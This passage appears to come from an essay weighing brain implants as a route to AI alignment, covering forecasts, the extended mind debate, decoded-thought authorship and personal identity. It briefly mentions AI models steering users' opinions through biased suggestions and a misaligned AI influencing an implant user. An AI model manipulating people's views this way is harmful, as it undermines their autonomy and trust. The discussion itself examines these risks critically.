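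Forecasts of slower AI progress leave more time for people with implants to work on alignment. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence will arrive before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050. Under the report's demanding definition, the AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. On this forecast, people who received a useful implant in 2035 would have 15 years to work on alignment. However, the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is underestimating progress.

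Implants could also arrive by the predicted dates without making people more intelligent. A healthy person could receive a Neuralink implant in 2029 and gain only another way to move a cursor. Ramez Naam, a technologist whom Urban interviewed in 2017, thought it might be 50 years before people without disabilities began getting implants. A commenter in *Biological superintelligence*, another Effective Altruism Forum thread, claims without citations that most people in the field expect general AI to arrive before implants that usefully extend the brain.

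Musk rejected genetic enhancement because a child takes 20 years to grow up, and said, "We just don't have that amount of time." He is right if the fast forecasts are correct, but under the slow one, a child conceived in 2027 would be 22 or 23 in 2050 and might just be starting a research career. The same objection applies to implants if making them safe and useful takes as long.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who favours making people more intelligent, avoids this race by proposing that governments stop the development of more powerful AI. Researchers could then use the halt to work on enhancement. That implants are developing slowly is a weaker objection to his plan than to Musk's, but governments might have to maintain the halt for decades as a result.

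More intelligent people could also build dangerous AI sooner. If implants doubled the speed of both alignment research and AI development, alignment would be no further along when dangerous AI arrived. niplav sees a possible exception if a company gave its implants only to alignment researchers. Enhancement might also speed up alignment research more than AI development, which depends heavily on chips and electricity that cleverer researchers can't produce just by thinking. But AI companies could pay more for the implants.

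A lack of intelligence may not be the main obstacle to making AI safe. niplav points out that many people developing AI are already very intelligent, and that enhanced people might become "drunk with power". One reply to the post proposes linking human brains together instead of building general AI, arguing that people already share human values on average. But highly capable groups have fought wars against one another throughout history. Enhancement would be safer if it also improved judgement and cooperation, but nobody knows how to build an implant that does this.

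### Russell's objection

In *Human Compatible*, Russell suggests that if people need brain surgery to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake somewhere. He would rather change the machines. Engineers can rewrite software and send it to millions of computers, but each brain needs its own operation. At the 20,000 operations a year that Neuralink reportedly projects for 2031, reaching a billion people would take 50,000 years, and even at a thousand times that rate it would take 50.

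The objection doesn't prove that merging would fail. Surgeons operate on people injured in car crashes, even though safer cars would have been better. Musk also agrees that building superintelligent AI is a mistake. He told Urban so in 2015, and two years later said that his warnings had had no effect. He regards merging as the best remaining option if people won't stop building it.

Russell's view is more persuasive on what people should try first. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a critical review by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, quotes Russell's rejection of any method that guarantees people won't understand how the resulting AI works. Nobody fully understands the brain, so merging it with an AI that isn't fully understood either would make the whole harder to check. Hanson thinks Russell is too concerned with absolute control, but even someone who accepts less control would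 want to know which part of a merged mind was making the decisions.

Urban asked whether a fast link would be enough, given how much faster computers think. Musk replied that it wouldn't solve everything but was "directionally correct". That claim is easier to defend than premise 5, but it still depends on what the link does and which AI it connects to, because a link that lets a misaligned AI influence its user could make people less safe.

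### What would still be useful

After weighing the arguments, niplav valued BCI research for alignment about 50% more than before, but still preferred other approaches. Some safety benefits don't depend on merging. For example, brain signals showing that a person has noticed a mistake could serve as an extra trigger to stop a robot working beside them, as long as an ordinary emergency switch still worked.

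Recordings could also help researchers who study how people judge and cooperate. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research plan by neuroscientists and AI researchers, recommends investigating whether training on brain data makes AI more robust, and whether methods for studying brains can help people understand artificial networks. Researchers could do much of this work with existing scanners and volunteers, without waiting for healthy people to get implants.

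The most immediate use of a direct link may be to include people whom AI developers now find hard to consult. Zhang, Shen and colleagues designed their system with ALS patients in mind, though they tested it only on healthy volunteers. If a company trains its AI on typed or spoken feedback, people who can't type or speak have little influence on what it learns. Even a slow implant that only records brain activity, without sending signals back, would let them object to an answer.

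## Would an enhanced person's intelligence still be human, and still their own?

Musk expects people with a fast enough brain link to regard an AI's solutions as their own, but the brain stimulation experiments showed that people can be wrong about which thoughts are theirs. Whether the ability to find those solutions would belong to the person depends on what makes something part of a mind. It is also unclear whether someone would remain the same person after a drastic enough change to their brain. Even if they did, people could disagree about whether "human intelligence" means what someone can do unaided or what they can do with their tools.

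### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that things outside the skull can be part of a person's mind when they play the right role. Their first example is the computer game Tetris. A player can rotate a falling piece mentally, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether the piece will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a neural implant that rotates the image as fast as the computer does. They argue that if rotating the piece mentally is thinking, then so is using the implant, and so is using the button, which differs from the implant only in where the rotation happens.

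Their best-known example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to the same place. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because four things are true of him:

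1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it contains relevant information.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what he finds automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

They are less sure about the fourth condition, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing.

One of their examples counts against Musk's idea that the speed of the link determines how fully people merge with AI. Clark and Chalmers imagine Lucy, whose memory has only a slow connection to the rest of her brain, to answer the objection that Inga's memory is connected to her mind much faster than Otto's notebook is to his. They argue that Lucy still believes the museum is on 53rd Street, as long as she can recall it without a struggle. If they are right, a link needs to be fast enough for easy access, but further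 speed makes no difference to whether something is part of the mind, so a phone could qualify without surgery.

### Is the notebook really part of Otto's mind?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that being connected to a thing doesn't make something part of it. They joke that Clark would explain why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 by saying it was coupled to a mathematician. A nerve, for example, makes a muscle contract but isn't part of the muscle.

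Adams and Aizawa think that whether a process is cognitive depends on what happens inside it, and that it must involve some meaning that doesn't come from a convention. A white flag means surrender only because people agreed that it would, and the words in Otto's notebook get their meaning in the same way. Nobody had to agree on which brain activity would stand for a dog. Adams and Aizawa add that brains, DVD players and digital cameras all process information, but in such different ways that one science is unlikely to cover both brains and tools.

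Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that coupling is supposed to make a notebook part of a larger system that thinks, even if the notebook itself doesn't. A part doesn't need every property of the whole, and a single neuron in the visual cortex doesn't think either. He imagines Martians whose brains can store a picture of a page of text to read later. Most people would call this memory, although the text gets its meaning from convention, as Otto's notes do.

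This answers the joke about the pencil well, but it leaves the main disagreement open. Adams and Aizawa could say that the Martians' picture is only storage until somebody reads it. They also admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive. Researchers could test whether memories held in an implant fade, or interfere with one another, as biological memories do. Even if they don't, Clark could still say that the implant is part of the mind, because he cares about what the information does for the person. The dispute is therefore largely about how to define "cognitive".

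### Three implants

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools. He cites evidence that professional Go players made more original moves after AI surpassed them, but he also says that people will have to learn when to trust AI. That is hard to reconcile with the third condition, automatic acceptance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that a careful user checks what a language model produces, whereas Otto doesn't check his notebook. The paper concludes that a well-used model is something people consult, not an extension of the mind in the original sense.

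Three hypothetical implants show how much depends on this condition. The first does arithmetic when the user asks, the second completes the user's sentences, and the third proposes decisions that the user nearly always accepts.

| Implant | Used constantly | Easy to access | Accepted automatically | Consciously accepted in the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it proves reliable | The method, but not each answer |
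| Sentences | Yes | Yes | Not by a careful user | No |
| Decisions | Yes | Yes | Nearly always | The general aims, at most |

The arithmetic implant is the easiest case. Its user thinks of 17 × 23, and 391 comes to mind. Clark and Chalmers mention implanted calculators as a possible part of a person's basic mental equipment. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates their claim about processing from their claim about beliefs. As for beliefs, it would be odd to say that the user already believes the answer to every multiplication the chip could do. As for processing, the user can calculate faster than before, much like someone who has learned a trick for mental arithmetic. They set the problem and know what the answer is for. They may not know how the chip got the answer, but people don't know how their brains retrieve 7 × 8 either.

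The sentence implant contributes more of the content. Suppose its user starts to say "I'd love to come, but" and the implant adds "I have to work on Saturday". The implant has only saved time if the user was about to say this, but if the real reason was a dislike of parties, the user now has an excuse that came from the implant's language model. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo coined the word "midtended" for such cases in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), because they fall between intending something oneself and extending one's mind with a tool.

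The user may also come to agree with the suggestions. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those who used an AI assistant that favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey shifted towards it too. A user could therefore sincerely hold an opinion that began as an autocomplete suggestion. People also pick up opinions from friends and newspapers, but they can usually tell that someone else is talking.

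The decision implant meets the first three conditions at least as well as Otto's notebook, yet its user seems least in charge. If the user accepts 98 of every 100 proposals, each answer conveys only about 0.14 bits.

A user who accepts nearly all of an implant's proposals may still be in control, because the implant may simply be good at predicting what the user wants. Researchers could test this by secretly mixing ten bad proposals into a set of 500. A user who rejects exactly those ten and a user who rejects ten harmless ones instead would both accept 98 per cent, but only the first is exercising useful judgement. Such experiments can settle whether the implant is in control, though not what counts as part of a mind.

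It also matters who starts the process. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, built a system that answers questions about the extended mind by looking up passages in 58 of Clark's publications. They concluded that this library probably didn't extend the language model's "mind", partly because a separate program ran the searches and passed the results to the model, whereas Otto opens his own notebook. By analogy, the arithmetic implant runs when the person requests it, but the decision implant controls when it gives input and on what.

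The person might even become an accessory to the machine. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* questions whether a human is always at the centre of an extended mind, and describes machine systems that use people as parts. An AI could, for example, make all the plans and rely on a human for signatures. In lectures at the University of Lisbon, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) made a related argument about society, that many people are already becoming nodes in a "global brain network" of AI services.

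Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, give a reason to distinguish thinking from control. They say a moral agent must be able to choose freely, consider what is right, and act on the conclusion. They imagine Riku, who can't read other people's emotions until a smart helmet does it for him, and Reko, whose AI assistant plans his day so thoroughly that he stops making his own choices. The helmet gives Riku an ability he needs to act morally, while the assistant takes one away from Reko. The philosophers suggest counting a device as part of the agent in cases like Riku's and as an outside influence in cases like Reko's.

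This matches most people's reactions, but a device could do both. The decision implant might help a forgetful person keep promises while also steering which promises they make. It would then be better to consider each ability separately than to decide whether the whole device belongs to the person.

### Does it matter that a device is inside the skull?

The two sides of the philosophical dispute agree that location alone doesn't decide whether something is part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers would count a notebook if it played the right role. Adams and Aizawa think that cognition happens in the brain because of the way brains work. By their reasoning, a calculator chip whose symbols get their meaning from engineers would be no more cognitive in someone's head than on their desk.

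Location does matter in practice. An implant is always within reach, so it easily meets the access condition, but it also makes the source of an idea harder to notice. Clark and Chalmers quote a science-fiction novel in which a character named Zhang asks the time and the answer comes to him, and he can no longer tell what he knows from what the system has supplied.

A device inside the skull is also harder to remove and more harmful to tamper with. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* considers what the extended mind thesis would mean for a legal right to mental integrity. If a notebook can be part of a mind, damaging it might be an offence against the person and not just their property. But *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that we don't have to settle first whether a device is part of the mind. If someone relies on a system to reason, anyone who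 cuts it off owes them a justification in proportion to what they lose, even if the system is only a support. This is sensible, because an implant maker that switches off a customer's memory aid does the same harm either way.

### Who is the author of a decoded thought?

Jiang counts a decoded state as a person's expression only once that person has selected, recognised and authorised it. His reason is partly social. Courts, contracts and ordinary conversation depend on knowing who meant what, so somebody has to take responsibility for an expression. He thinks this would hold even if science showed that the conscious self is an illusion, because people would still need to know who had made a promise.

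Taken literally, the requirement is stricter than the one for ordinary speech. People blurt things out, and some only discover what they think by saying it, yet listeners still treat the words as theirs. Speakers hear themselves and can take a remark back, so the chance to correct an error may be enough in conversation. Casey Harrell's synthetic voice works roughly this way, since he hears it almost as soon as he tries to speak. But signing a contract or ordering a money transfer should require explicit confirmation.

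A user's approval of a decoded sentence is also weaker evidence of authorship than it seems. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter secretly gave them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. A user who glances at a decoded sentence and approves it may miss that it differs from what they meant, especially if it is fluent and plausible. Researchers could measure how often this happens by altering some sentences before the user sees them.

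Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six people who had received NeuroVista's seizure-warning implant, the device that Rita Leggett wanted to keep. The implant only gave warnings and did not stimulate the brain, but it changed how some of them saw themselves. In the 2017 report on these interviews, some participants felt more confident and in control, and one felt that the device had become part of her. Others described distress and a loss of control.

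Studies of deep brain stimulation have also found mixed reactions. Gilbert's group interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's disease. Some felt like strangers to themselves after surgery, while others felt the treatment had restored something the disease had taken. In an earlier French study led by Michael Schüpbach, 19 of 29 patients reported feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves. Johannes Kögel and colleagues interviewed nine BCI users and reported in 2020 that the users saw themselves as actively operating the technology.

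These numbers are too small to show how common each reaction is. The patients also had serious illnesses, and many people with Parkinson's change their medication after surgery, so the electrodes may not have caused every change the patients noticed. Gilbert later reviewed the literature on personality changes from deep brain stimulation and warned that claims about them went beyond the evidence. Nobody has interviewed healthy people with enhancing implants, because there aren't any. A good study would interview such people and their families before surgery and for years afterwards.

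### Would the same person survive?

In *Artificial You* (2019), Schneider asks whether someone who merged with AI would still be there to enjoy the result. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An enhancement benefits you only if the enhanced person is still you.
2. Whether it is still you depends on what makes someone the same person over time.
3. Enthusiasts for merging tend to assume that a person is a pattern of information, which could run on a chip as well as in a brain.
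4. This view doesn't guarantee survival, because a radical enhancement changes the pattern.
5. Rival views don't guarantee it either. If a person is a particular living brain, replacing enough of it would end them. If a person is a soul, nobody knows whether the soul would stay.
6. So merging with AI may end the person who chose it.

She also objects to the pattern view because patterns can be copied. If a machine scanned someone's brain and built two people with the same memories, those two different people couldn't both be the original. Having the right pattern therefore can't be enough to make someone the same person. This is a strong objection to the idea that people could survive by uploading themselves to a computer, but it is weaker when someone keeps their brain and adds a device to it.

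Premise 4 needs a limit on how much a person's pattern can change before that person ceases to exist. People acquire skills, lose memories and revise their values all their lives, and few would say that learning a language kills a person. Schneider is right that the pattern view gives no clear limit. But her argument shows only that merging might be fatal, not how likely that is, and its strength depends on the device. Today's implants record from neurons or stimulate them and aren't designed to replace them. The argument is much more worrying for the near-total replacement of the brain that Bostrom thought superintelligence would require.

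Some people hope to avoid the problem by replacing the brain gradually. There may then be no sharp moment at which the person ends, but that doesn't show that they survive. If surgeons swapped one neuron for a chip that did the same job, the person would surely survive, and the same seems true of the next swap. But similar reasoning would imply that nobody could go bald, because losing one hair never makes the difference.

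Chalmers offers a better argument for survival. In 1995 he imagined replacing neurons with chips that copied their effects exactly. The person would still behave as before and describe colours as vivid. If consciousness faded during the replacement, they would be badly wrong about their own experience while their thinking worked perfectly. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that consciousness would probably remain. But his argument requires chips that do exactly what the neurons did, and an enhancement is supposed to do something different.

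Schneider proposes testing whether chips can support consciousness by replacing a small part of someone's brain with a chip and asking whether anything seems to be missing. If the person reported a gap, that would be useful evidence. An answer that nothing was missing would be less useful, because a chip that copied the neurons' effects on speech would produce that answer even if the experience were gone.

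In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit rejected premise 1. He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a man's brain into a different body, so that two people woke up with his memories and character. Neither can be the same person as the original, because both have an equal claim. But Parfit thought this outcome was about as good for the man as ordinary survival. He concluded that what matters is the psychological connection between earlier and later stages, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, rather than identity.

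These connections come in degrees. Parfit called two stages of a person strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct connections as a normal person has from one day to the next. He called them continuous if a chain of strong connections joins them. Suppose each upgrade to an implant preserves 90 per cent of a person's connections. Each version is then strongly connected to the next, but 48 per cent of the original connections remain after seven upgrades, and about 10 per cent after 22. The last version is continuous with the first but shares few direct connections with it, as may be true of an old woman and the child she was.

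Parfit thought that once we knew all this, there might be nothing more to discover about whether the final person was "really" the first. His view makes the practical question easier to study, because researchers could compare someone's memories, aims and attachments before and after an upgrade. It won't satisfy anyone who believes in a soul or thinks that a person is a particular brain, and no experiment could refute them. It also points to a danger that doesn't depend on replacing any neurons, since an AI that slowly changed someone's aims through its advice could break more of these psychological connections than a chip that did their arithmetic.

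### With or without tools

An ordinary intelligence test measures what people can do without help. In the arithmetic part of the Wechsler test, the most widely used test for adults, people solve problems without pencil or paper. Some definitions of intelligence don't depend on how the work gets done. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Bostrom and Sandberg's 2009 definition of cognitive enhancement includes improvements to external as well as internal systems for processing information, so by their definition a notebook can enhance someone's thinking.

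Writing and calculators changed the standard for achievement long ago. Nobody thinks less of a historian for taking notes, and the American college admission test, the SAT, has allowed calculators since 1994. These tools had less effect on what counts as unaided ability, and the evidence suggests that they don't automatically improve that ability. In the 1970s Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai people of Liberia, some of whom had learned a local script without going to school. Literacy improved particular skills, such as explaining things clearly, but made little difference to general reasoning. Aimee Ellington's 2003 pooled analysis of 54 studies found that using calculators in class generally didn't harm pupils' skills when they took tests without them.

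AI may have a different effect because it can do the part of the work that people learn from. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than those without one. Once they lost access to it, they did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had one. A version designed to give hints largely avoided this harm. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* similarly emphasises that AI can change who contributes what to a task, for example when its answer leads a student to reframe the problem.

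Counting everything a person achieves with tools would also make premise 4 of the bandwidth argument trivially true, since anyone can pass on an AI's answers unchanged. A fairer measure of what the person adds is the combined score minus the AI's score alone. This measure doesn't depend on whether we call the AI part of the person's mind. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people raised the score by 17 percentage points when identifying birds and lowered it by 4 when spotting fake reviews.

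The philosopher Nicholas Agar worries more about what people would lose than about measurement. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he accepts moderate enhancement but opposes raising abilities far beyond what humans can now do. He argues that much of what people value depends on the kind of beings they are. A chess player enjoys finding a clever combination because it is hard to see. If an implant made every combination obvious, the player would win more games but lose the experience that made them worth playing. Friendships could suffer similarly if one friend found the other's conversation extremely slow.

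Bostrom answered this kind of worry in *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). As children grow, they give up games they love and gain interests they couldn't have understood before. He thinks adults could continue this process if they changed gradually and kept their most important projects. He and the philosopher Toby Ord had proposed a "reversal test" in 2006. Under this test, anyone who thinks raising intelligence would be bad should say whether lowering it would be good. If they reject both, they need to explain why the present level happens to be best.

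Agar's explanation is that people's values and relationships have grown up around their present abilities. But this supports caution about large or sudden changes more than a permanent limit, since values can also adapt. Studies of people with modest enhancements could show whether they drift away from their friends or lose interest in things they used to love, but not whether the gains were worth the losses. A person may have different values before and after the enhancement, and isn't a neutral judge at either time.

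Whether an enhanced person's intelligence would still be "human" is mostly a matter of definition. Someone with an implant would still belong to the human species. Bostrom uses "posthuman" only for general capacities, such as overall cognition, that greatly exceed what anyone can now reach without new technology. By that definition, a chip that did arithmetic wouldn't make its user posthuman, however fast it was.

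Testing an adult who received an implant a year ago with the device switched off would be a reasonable way to measure their natural ability. But Clark and Chalmers suggest that brains develop to complement the tools people grow up with. For someone who had used an implant since childhood, the same test would measure how well they coped with losing it rather than what they could have done if they had never had one.
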